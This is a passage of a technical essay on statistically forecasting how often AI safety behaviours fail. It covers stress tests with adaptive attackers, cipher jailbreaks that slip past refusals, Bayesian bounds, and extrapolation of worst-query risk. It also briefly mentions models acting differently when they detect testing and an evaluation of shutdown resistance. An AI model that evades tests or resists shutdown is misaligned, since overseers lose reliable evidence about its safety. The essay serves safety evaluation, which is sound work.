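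The developer could estimate the ordinary level of pressure from usage records by counting how often real users return to a refused request. Most sessions will probably have no such returns. The choice of link is then especially important, because an inverse-power link predicts no wear at zero pressure, while a log-linear link predicts some. A test with no hostile turns would show which prediction is more accurate.

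Existing results can't supply the link, because Salmani and Lewis used only one kind of adversary, and its pressure wasn't constant. Fitting a link would require testing at several fixed levels of persistence and checking that the simulated user keeps to them.

### A more skilled attacker

Skill is harder to put on a scale. A tester could rank several attackers, such as language models of increasing ability given the same instructions and number of attempts, but couldn't tell from the ranking alone whether the fourth attacker applies twice as much stress as the second. Relabelling levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 2, 4 and 8 would change the extrapolation without changing the data, as changing the link did in the invented example.

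More skilled attackers may also use different methods. A novice might ask directly for dangerous instructions, while an expert might hide the request in a cipher. If the model refuses direct requests but fails to recognise enciphered ones, the expert's success rate is a poor predictor of the novice's. The forecast would also need to account for the mix of skill among real users, because a few experts could cause most of the failures.

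An adaptive attacker applies stress that varies with the model's replies. It reads each refusal, changes tactics and stops when something works. If one model complies with the third mild request and another only with the fiftieth elaborate one, the test records a success against each, although the two models faced very different stress. The final success rate also depends largely on when the attacker gives up.

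Engineers sometimes raise the stress on a product until it fails, but in a step-stress test they fix the stress levels and the time at each level in advance, so they know the stress at every moment. The Bureau of Indian Standards also says that the test should not change the kinds of failure that occur or their relative frequencies.

A tester can use an adaptive attacker to find attacks, then freeze each attack and measure the model's failure rate on new requests that use it. The requests should be new because the attacker kept each attack for its success on the old ones. The tester still has to estimate how often people would use such an attack, and work out how the failure rate with it relates to the rate without it.

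Testers can also increase the stress inside the model by amplifying the unwanted tendency. Under any of these stresses, a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Choosing the levels

Two levels of stress are enough to estimate a link with two constants, but checking the link's form requires at least three. The lowest level should be as close to ordinary use as is practical. In the invented example, the proportional link gives a rate of 0.20 at level 2, and the log-linear link gives 0.28. Over twenty sessions of 50 turns at that level, the average wear would be about 10 under the proportional link and 14 under the log-linear link, with a standard error of about 0.8. A small test near ordinary use could therefore show which link fits better, whereas more sessions at levels 4 and 8 could not.

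A third level above the others would be less useful. The two links also differ at level 16, where they predict rates of 1.6 and 3.2, but such a high stress is more likely to cause a new kind of failure. Testing there also leaves the behaviour near level 1 untested. Escobar and Meeker note that accelerated tests usually provide little information about errors in the link near ordinary conditions.

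In one of the hardware examples, testers ran an electronic device at its ordinary temperature of 10°C as well as at higher ones. They found no failures among 30 units at 10°C, 10 among 100 at 40°C, 9 among 20 at 60°C and 14 among 15 at 80°C. The 30 units without a failure were still useful, because they would have been evidence against a link between temperature and failure that predicted many failures at 10°C.

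Meeker and colleagues also list testing equal numbers at every level as a pitfall. Suppose the failure rates at three levels are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the tester can run 30,000 sessions. An equal split gives about 10, 100 and 1,000 failures, with a sampling error of about 32% at the lowest level. Running 27,000 sessions at the lowest level, 2,500 at the middle and 500 at the highest gives about 27, 25 and 50 failures and reduces that error to about 19%.

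Hardware testers can't always do this. *Accelerated Degradation Tests* (Meeker, Escobar and Lu, 1999) describes a test of the Device B amplifier chip that was used to forecast 15 years of use. Engineers ran fewer chips at the lower temperatures because they had few places to test them and each chip took longer to degrade.

An AI tester can run many copies of a model at once, and short replies are cheap. Broadwater's cost example comes to 95 cents for 11,250 replies, including automatic judging, or about $84 per million. If the ordinary failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a million ordinary replies will contain about 100 failures. The tester may then not need stress, though people will still have to check the automatic judge. Stress is more useful for rarer failures and for long agent runs, where each session costs much more.

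The tester should use the same requests at every stress level, as Broadwater did at each temperature, so that differences between requests aren't mistaken for effects of the stress. The tester can check a link by fitting it without the lowest level and seeing how well it predicts the failures there. If several links pass, the tester should use all of them in the forecast, since they are likely to disagree most at the ordinary level.

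## Bayesian extrapolation and the bound a stress test supports

After a stress test, the tester is still unsure how fast the safety behaviour wears and how the wear depends on stress. Bayesian inference carries both uncertainties into the forecast. The tester begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantities. Bayes' rule combines it with the test results to give a posterior, which describes what the tester should believe afterwards. If θ stands for the wear parameters and the constants of the link, and s₀ for the ordinary level of stress, the forecast is

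P(T ≤ t | data) = ∫ P(T ≤ t | θ, s₀) p(θ | data) dθ.

This is the predictive failure probability. It averages the failure probability over all the values of θ that the tester still considers possible.

### Updating the scale of a gamma process

The update is simple if the tester knows the shape of the gamma process but not its scale u. Let v = 1/u, and let S be the total shape of the observed steps and W their total wear. The likelihood of v is proportional to v^S e^(−vW). If the prior for v is a gamma distribution with shape c and rate d, the posterior is a gamma distribution with shape c + S and rate d + W. The prior therefore has the same effect as an earlier test with total shape c and total wear d. Xu uses this update within a larger method that also estimates the shape. New readings only add to S and W, so the software doesn't have to store the old ones.

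The predictive failure probability also has an exact form,

P(T ≤ t | data) = P(B ≥ D/(D + d + W)),

where D is the threshold and B follows a beta distribution with parameters A(t) and c + S.

In the invented example, where the true scale is 1 and the threshold is 10, suppose the tester starts with c = d = 1 and the average wear in the test matches the true process:

| What the tester knows about the scale | Failed by turn 20 | Failed by turn 50 |
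|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 0.05% | 2.9% |
| 40 sessions of 50 turns | 0.06% | 3.2% |
| 4 sessions of 50 turns | 0.22% | 5.8% |

With four sessions, the forecast for turn 50 doubles and the forecast for turn 20 more than quadruples. For 950,000 sessions of 20 turns, the expected number of failures rises from about 470 to about 2,070, but the median forecast is only about 550. All these sessions share one true scale, and a small chance that it is much larger pulls the average up, so a developer should see the whole distribution.

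The shape is usually unknown too. Leadbetter and colleagues put priors on the average speed of wear and on its volatility, the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean, because people can judge these more easily than a shape and a scale. Before fitting the model, they simulate wear from the prior to check whether it looks plausible. A tester of refusals could use the same check to reject a prior under which most ordinary sessions fail within three turns.

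Stress may change the scale of a gamma process as well as its shape. The thesis *Assessing Reliability of Highly Reliable Products Using Accelerated Degradation Test Design* fitted a gamma process to carbon-film resistors and let both parameters depend on stress. Models that let only the shape depend on stress significantly underestimated reliability in ordinary use. At high stress, the fitted scale was close to the constant that those models assume. It differed greatly from that constant only under ordinary conditions, which were outside the range of the test.

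### Many prompts

A tester who uses many prompts can give each one its own scale. In a hierarchical model, the reciprocal scales come from a common gamma distribution with parameters c and d, which the tester estimates from all the prompts together. A prompt with total shape Sᵢ and total wear Wᵢ then has an expected scale of

(d + Wᵢ)/(c + Sᵢ − 1).

Suppose c = 5 and d = 4, so that the average scale across prompts is 1. One prompt produces 20 units of wear over 10 units of shape in two sessions of 50 turns. This result alone gives a scale of 2, but the hierarchical estimate is 24/14, or about 1.7, because two sessions are weak evidence that the prompt is unusual. After twenty sessions with the same average wear, the estimate would be 1.96.

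Most prompts in ordinary use have not been tested. For a new prompt from this population, the predictive failure probability is 8.2% by turn 50 and 0.87% by turn 20, compared with 2.9% and 0.05% if every prompt had a scale of 1. More sessions with the same prompts would not reduce these figures, because the prompts themselves differ. The tester needs many prompts to learn how much they differ. Ten prompts with a thousand sessions each still provide only ten draws from the population, and if the tester chose them for being difficult, they do not represent ordinary use.

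### When the data cannot choose the link

Bayesian inference can average over link functions as well as over parameters. In the invented test at stress levels 4 and 8, the proportional link gave a 2.9% chance of failure by turn 50 in ordinary use, and the log-linear link gave 68%. Both links fit the two measured rates exactly. If the tester has the same prior beliefs about those rates under either link, the data are equally probable under both, and the posterior weights equal the prior weights. With equal weights, the forecast is

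0.5 × 2.9% + 0.5 × 68% ≈ 36%.

The 36% forecast comes from weighting the two links equally. From the same sessions, a tester who gave the proportional link 80% of the weight would have forecast 16%, and one who gave it 20% would have forecast 55%. Neither link predicts a failure rate near 36%, so a developer who planned for that rate would be badly wrong whichever link was true.

A few sessions at a lower stress can distinguish the proportional link from the log-linear one. Suppose the tester runs five sessions of 50 turns at level 2 and finds an average wear of 10, as the proportional link predicts. This result is about 37 times as probable under the proportional link as under the log-linear one, and it lowers the forecast from 36% to about 5%.

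Even then, the forecast depends on which links the tester considered. The square-root link also fits the results at levels 4 and 8, and it predicts a 29% chance of failure. The five new sessions favour the proportional link over the square-root link by only 3 to 1. If the tester had started with equal weights on all three links, the forecast would be 11%. A link that the tester leaves out has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability stays at zero whatever the data.

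### No failures in 10,000 trials

A stress test may also end with no failures at all. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 10,000 trials, the bound is 0.0003. The true rate may be far lower, but any rate above 0.0003 would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests.

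A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives practically the same bound. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m will also be clean is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 10,000 clean trials, this probability is about 50% for the next 10,000 trials and about 1% for the next million.

The trials have to be independent. If the tester runs 100 prompts 100 times each, and each prompt either always fails or never fails, the test contains only 100 independent trials. The bound is then about 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be with 10,000 independent trials.

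The strength of the evidence from a clean record also depends on which failure rates the tester wants to tell apart. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests. A clean record on this test is about 14 times as probable under a failure rate of 0.5% as under 1%, which makes it strong evidence for the lower rate, but only 1.3 times as probable under a rate of 1 in 2,000 as under 1 in 1,000. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

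Stress can make each trial more informative. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single unsuccessful attempt then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure, if the unsafe model fails on 1 in 1,000 such prompts and the safe one on 1 in 2,000. An unsuccessful attempt would provide no evidence if the attack succeeded 90% of the time against both models, so a high attack success rate does not show that a test is informative. Even a very informative attack only separates safe models from unsafe ones, and a forecast also needs the failure rate in ordinary use.

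### Dividing by the acceleration factor

If stress makes failures K times as common, the ordinary failure rate is the stressed rate divided by K. With 10,000 clean stressed trials and a known factor of 100, the 95% bound in ordinary use is

0.0003/100 = 0.000003.

The stressed trials then provide as much evidence as a million ordinary ones. If the tester knows only that K is at least 1, the bound stays at 0.0003. If stress can make the model safer, the bound rises. With the factor of 0.4 that Broadwater measured for GPT-OSS-20B at a higher temperature, the bound would be 0.00075.

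Even modest doubt about K can make the bound much higher. Suppose the tester is 90% sure that K is 100 but gives a 10% chance to the stress having no effect. With a uniform prior on the stressed failure rate, the 95% bound rises from 0.000003 to about 0.00007, more than twenty times higher. This is because a 95% bound can leave out only 5% of the total probability, so it has to cover at least half of the 10% assigned to the stress having no effect.

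A clean record can be evidence that the stress did nothing. If the ordinary failure rate were 1 in 100,000, a stress with K = 100 would raise it to 1 in 1,000, and 10,000 trials would almost certainly include a failure. A tester with good reason to expect that ordinary rate should therefore conclude from a clean record that the stress probably didn't work. One check is to apply the same stress to a model known to fail occasionally and see whether it fails more often, although K may differ between models.

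### Failures that stress does not provoke

Different kinds of failure have different acceleration factors. Let pⱼ be the ordinary rate of failure mode j and Kⱼ its factor. If failures are rare enough that two modes hardly ever coincide, the ordinary and stressed rates are

p = p₁ + … + pₘ and q = K₁p₁ + … + Kₘpₘ.

Replacing every factor in the second sum by the smallest one, K_min, can only make the sum smaller. So q ≥ K_min p, and therefore

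p ≤ q/K_min.

The ordinary failure rate is at most the stressed rate divided by the smallest acceleration factor of any failure mode. Suppose a hostile user makes failures from pressure 100 times as likely, but doesn't change the rate of failures from forgotten safety rules. The smallest factor is then 1, so 10,000 stressed trials without a failure give a bound of 0.0003 on the ordinary rate. The factor of 100 doesn't lower this bound, because every remaining failure could come from a forgotten rule.

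If the stress test can't provoke one of the failure modes at all, K_min is zero and the test supports no bound. For example, short hostile sessions end before a model could forget a rule over a long conversation, so even a million clean trials would provide no evidence of how often it forgets.

Session length alone can cause this problem. In the invented example, a test of 1,000 sessions, each 20 turns long, has a 61% chance of finding no failures. That result would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. The bound is correct for sessions of that length, but 46% of sessions fail by turn 100.

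The tester can restore a bound by including some ordinary trials, which provoke every mode at its ordinary rate, including modes nobody has thought of. If 1,000 of the 10,000 trials are ordinary, every mode has a factor of at least 0.1 over the whole test, and the bound is 0.003, the same as the 1,000 ordinary trials would have given on their own.

For known modes, separate tests do better. Suppose the tester runs 10,000 hostile trials with a factor of 100 for giving in, and 10,000 long harmless conversations with a factor of 20 for forgetting. Neither test finds a failure. To have 95% confidence in both bounds together, the tester calculates each at 97.5%, which replaces 3/n by 3.7/n. The total is

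0.00037/100 + 0.00037/20 ≈ 0.000022.

This is about fourteen times lower than 0.0003, but it covers only the two modes and relies on both factors.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) calculates upper bounds on the total probability of modes that a test has not yet found. It checks these bounds by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions at random from a collection of 4,961, in which the true probability of the missing modes is known. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic estimate of this probability, divides the number of modes seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 30 modes appeared once each in 3,000 sessions, unseen modes would account for roughly 1% of sessions. Such methods suit samples of ordinary use. In a stress test, they estimate how often new modes would appear under the same stress, so they leave out any mode that the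 stress cannot provoke.

An agent's chance of failing may depend on everything that has happened before, so bounding it requires a further condition. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-stage task. The tester starts the agent from a prepared state at each stage and records whether it gets through. A clean record supports a bound for deployment only if the success rate in the test is at least as high as the agent's chance of success after every possible history. The paper calls this the transport assumption and notes that the test doesn't check it.

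Multiplying the average success rates of a task's stages can underestimate how often an agent completes the task, even when each average is correct. Suppose that in one deployment in 100, some hidden condition lets the agent pass every stage, and in the others it passes none. Each stage then has an average success rate of 1%. Multiplying the rates for a two-stage task gives 1 in 10,000, but the agent completes the task in 1 deployment in 100.

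The bound also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four stages and ten unsuccessful trials at each. At 97.5% confidence, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

### How much reliability a test can demonstrate

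Software engineers faced these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a flight-control system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

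Accelerated testing saves time only when inputs can be tested faster than they arrive in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if each input took a tenth of a second to test. A flight-control system already handles ten inputs a second, so testing at that rate would be no faster than real use. They add that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

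For short replies from a language model, checking the replies is harder than generating them. A 95% bound of one failure in a billion replies requires three billion replies without a failure, which would cost about $250,000 at the price in Broadwater's example. But if an automatic judge wrongly flags 1 safe reply in 1,000, people would have to read three million flagged replies, and the developer may replace the model before they finish.

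Combining several safeguards doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli describe a system in which three versions of a program vote on each answer, so that it fails only if at least two are wrong together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, joint failures occur on the order of once in 10 billion hours. But the true joint rate might be once in 10 million hours, and a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence predicts. An AI developer also assumes independence when multiplying the failure rate of a model by that of its filter, but an enciphered request might get past both.

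Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian inference. They show that for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours with probability

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. An observer can start with a stronger prior, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that prior. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must essentially have believed that figure before the test.

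Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that stress can close the gap. They think software failures come from specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than from a high level of some stress. Engineers also didn't know how to measure the stress of a program's environment well enough to relate one environment to another. Littlewood and Strigini therefore saw stress testing mainly as a way to find faults. The approach suits language models somewhat better, because the chance of an unsafe reply can rise gradually and a tester can measure it by repeated sampling. But a cipher that bypasses a refusal is the sort of specific combination they describe.

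### Assuming only part of a prior

Conservative Bayesian inference addresses the problem of choosing a prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". The method then gives the result least favourable to the claim of reliability among all priors that fit those beliefs (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

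Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much extra testing this caution requires. An assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. The conservative assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Within each range, the method places the probability where it most reduces confidence in the claim. The assessor then needs 46,861 demands without failure, about ten times as many.

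Salako and Muhammad recall an earlier result that, after a model fails and is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the test. With one failure, the test requires 9,229 demands in total under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative prior. A developer who retrains a model after each successful attack and counts only the trials without a failure since then claims more than this rule allows.

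A strong belief that a program has no faults can also make a conservative forecast favourable. Suppose an assessor has good evidence for a 90% chance that the program is fault-free, and assumes nothing about how often it fails if it does have a fault. After 10,000 clean trials, the worst prior consistent with this belief gives a 97% chance that the next 10,000 will be clean and a 90% chance that the next million will be, compared with 50% and about 1% under the uniform prior. But a single failure would prove that the program has a fault, and the guaranteed chance of future success would drop to zero because the assessor has assumed nothing about how often a faulty program fails.

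Such a belief is hard to justify for a language model, because sampling usually leaves some chance of an unsafe reply. An assessor could instead claim a 90% chance that the rate is below one in a billion, but would need evidence from outside the test. For ordinary software, Salako and Muhammad list possible evidence such as successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. Nobody can analyse a model's weights in as much detail as code, and successful use of an earlier version is relevant only if the new one behaves similarly.

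The method can also drop the assumption that trials are independent, as the title of *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) suggests. This matters because even small departures from independence can change the conclusions significantly, according to Salako and Muhammad.

### Imprecise priors for language models

HIP-LLM, a method by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, applies a related idea to language models. The assessor gives a range for each prior parameter, and the method returns a range of results. The paper's example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A beta prior with both parameters equal to 2 gives an estimated chance of heads of 0.36. If each parameter can be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate runs from 0.29 to 0.43, though the paper prints 0.31 to 0.38.

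The same approach would let the weight on each of the two links vary from 0 to 1, which recovers the full range from about 3% to 68% instead of a single 36%.

HIP-LLM also uses a hierarchy, grouping similar kinds of task so that results on one help to estimate success on another. It weights each kind by how often users request it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried it on four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using two coding and two reading benchmarks that measured correctness rather than safety.

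The mix of tasks made a large difference for GPT-4o, which answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on the other. Its chance of answering ten in a row correctly is about 26% if 90% of tasks resemble the first benchmark, and about 0.5% if 90% resemble the second. A forecast for a safety behaviour would need equally good information about what users ask.

A range of priors doesn't protect against an unlucky sample. In a simulation with small samples and a true success rate of 0.586, HIP-LLM's range of median estimates missed the true value in all three versions of the test. Even with the correct mix of tasks, the range was 0.574 to 0.582. The wider 90% intervals, which also allow for sampling error, included the true value.

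HIP-LLM excludes long conversations and agents, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 reading questions in a single session to see how the context grew. To represent the effect of memory, they raised the success rate on those questions from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945 and found that the forecast shifted smoothly. This tests how the method responds to a different average success rate, but not how it responds to a hazard that changes during a session. To model such a hazard, they point to older models of software reliability in which the chance of a failure depends on the result of the previous test.

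## Forecasting the worst of many queries from a small sample

Even if a safety behaviour doesn't degrade, the risk of failure grows with use, because more queries are more likely to include an unusually dangerous one. The rule of three bounds this risk using only a count of passes and failures. Jones and colleagues get more information from each test query by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it will be a failure.

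Testing one reply per query can miss much of the risk. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five open models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each request, an automatic judge flagged 1.6% of the requests as having harmful replies. When the model gave 10,000 sampled replies per request, the judge flagged at least one reply for 74% of requests. False alarms probably explain a small part of the 74%. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe replies, false alarms alone would cause it to flag 63% of requests, but it flagged only 18% for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

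### From ten scores to a forecast

The tester draws m queries at random, say 1,000, and estimates the elicitation probability p of each. The next step is to turn each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises and has no upper limit. The tester then ranks the scores. The highest of 1,000 stands for roughly the one-in-1,000 query, and the tenth highest for the one-in-100 query. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the tester estimates S at the i-th highest score as i/(m + 1) and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores,

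ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the score of the one-in-n query,

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))) turns it back into a probability. Jones and colleagues compare this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

Suppose that the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has one of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. On a straight line, the score rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in queries, so −ln p keeps shrinking by a third:

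| Queries | −ln p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1. If the tester had extended a straight line in ln p instead, the forecast would have reached 1 at 100,000 queries and 100 at a million.

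The forecast is sensitive to the highest scores. If the one-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 20,000, the forecast at 100,000 queries would be 0.006, compared with 0.039 if the probability were 1 in 5,000.

Estimating such small probabilities by sampling takes a very large number of replies. With p at one in a million, ten million replies to a single query would contain only about ten failures. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues therefore chose one sentence containing the dangerous fact and calculated the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This takes one run of the model per query but leaves out every other wording of the fact. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the chance of any harmful reply by sampling from an altered, less safe model and reweighting the results.

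### Why the highest scores might lie on a line

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Its central theorem, named after Fisher, Tippett and Gnedenko, states that under fairly general conditions the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, with

P(maximum ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

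where μ sets its location and β its spread. For large x, the chance of exceeding x is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), so its logarithm falls in a straight line. If the highest elicitation scores behave in this way, the tester can extend the line.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types applies. Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the error, measured as −ln p, falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used. Trying more queries resembles training for longer, because both search for a higher p. They present this as intuition rather than proof, and the main support for the line is that it often fits.

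Even a Gumbel-type tail may bend over the range that matters. Normally distributed scores have this type of tail, but their one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 values lie 2.33 and 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. A line through those two points would put the one-in-100,000 value at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. If the scores in the worked example were normally distributed, the true elicitation probability at 100,000 queries would be 0.007 instead of 0.017.

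### The worst query, the frequent failure and the total

Worst-query risk, one of three quantities the forecast can estimate, is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, it is about 0.017 for 100,000 queries. A person who found the worst query and sent it 100 times would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 51,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%, but only one in 2.4 billion has a probability above 50%. A developer worried about queries that reliably break the model would choose the higher threshold.

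Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of the n queries gets one reply. If the line in the example holds throughout the tail, 100,000 queries have a 12% chance of at least one failure and a million have a 74% chance. The aggregate risk at 100,000 queries is about seven times the worst-query risk, because many queries with lower failure probabilities also contribute. Aggregate risk is the relevant measure for forecasting how often ordinary users will meet a failure.

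### Tests on up to 90,000 queries

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 facts about making dangerous chemical or biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 queries meant to elicit each fact. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 for two Claude models and the two base models Anthropic had trained them from. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −ln p, which amounts to fitting a normal distribution to all the scores instead of using only the highest ten.

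The straight-line forecast of worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Typical queries strongly influence the log-normal fit but provide little information about the most dangerous queries. The straight-line forecasts also improved considerably as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, while the log-normal forecasts hardly changed.

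The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a hundredfold on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was still less than 0.02. But a hundredfold error in a tiny probability matters to a developer who expects billions of queries.

The line's advantage over the log-normal fit was greatest for behaviour frequency, where its average error was about sixfold, compared with more than 4,000-fold for the log-normal fit. With 1,000 test queries, the line's forecasts of aggregate risk were off by about twentyfold on average, and the log-normal fit's by about 300-fold.

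In a smaller test that came closer to real failures, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a keyword from the dangerous answer. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the worst query in the sample would remain the worst would have given an error of a factor of about 3. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but a later one did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

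They also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a business uses to set up a model for a job such as sales or medical advice. Under each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, for example on whether it would resist being shut down. The line's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has pushed that probability above 0.5, and in those cases the line was only slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18.

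No test went further than three orders of magnitude beyond its sample. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six.

### When the test queries come from a red team

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If a red team wrote the test queries, the forecast applies to a larger set of similar queries from that red team, not to ordinary use.

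A developer who knows how common such queries are can partly correct for this. If one deployed query in 1,000 resembles the red team's and the service receives 100 million queries a month, about 100,000 of them are of the tested kind. In the worked example, the developer should therefore use the forecast for 100,000 queries, which is 0.017, rather than the forecast for 100 million, which is 0.30. The red-team test makes dangerous queries 1,000 times as common as in ordinary use, much as a stress test makes failures more common. The forecast still omits the other 99.9 million queries, which may cause kinds of failure that the red team never tested for.

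The ranks also become meaningless if the red team keeps only its best attacks. If it tries 100,000 queries and submits the 100 most successful, the tester will treat the best one as a one-in-100 query when it is one in 100,000. The forecast for a larger number of queries will then be far too high. After release, adaptive attackers can make the forecast too low, because they may find attacks more effective than any in the sample.

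Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query without hostile intent could change its probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A benchmark in tidy English may therefore have a different tail from the same requests as users type them. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past usage or a small beta test. The developer would still have to compare the forecast with real traffic after release.

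### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error of the straight-line forecast into three parts. The first part comes from chance and remains even if the true tail is straight. The tester assigns the highest of 1,000 scores a frequency of one in 1,001, but scores that high may be rarer or more common. Because of how the ranks enter the fit, these errors on average make the line too steep and the forecast too high. When a tester forecasts the worst of 100 times as many queries as the sample contains, the average forecast would be correct for about 4.6 times as many queries as intended.

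The scatter around this excess is much larger than the excess itself, so the excess is not a dependable safety margin. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, with 44 test queries and 891 later ones, the average excess is equivalent to 2.7 times as many queries, but the typical scatter is a factor of about 20 in either direction. Placing the scores at slightly different ranks removes the average excess but leaves most of the scatter.

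The second part comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if the scores level off, as normally distributed ones do, and too low if they rise faster and faster in the tail.

The third part arises when the sample misses a rare and dangerous kind of query. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a cipher that defeats the model half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while 100,000 deployed queries will contain about ten. In the worked example, the tester would forecast a worst-query risk of 0.017 when the true figure is at least 0.5. Fitting the line differently would not correct this error, because the sample contains no cipher queries.

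The conference version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026), describes over-prediction as typical and notes that this errs on the side of safety. Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

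Jones and colleagues' forecasts for dangerous substances were too low only about a third of the time. The source of the queries may explain much of the difference from the WildChat result. One model wrote all the substance queries from a single set of instructions, so the queries for each substance were probably similar. Real users ask for many kinds of things, and a small sample will miss some of them. The WildChat result is therefore the better guide to ordinary use, although an offensive first word is a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon.

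### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of queries at random into a small group, which plays the part of the test, and a large one, which plays the part of deployment. They fit the line to the small group and compare it with the highest scores in the large group. The forecastability loss is the weighted sum of squared errors,

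L = Σⱼ wⱼ (forecastⱼ − observedⱼ)²,

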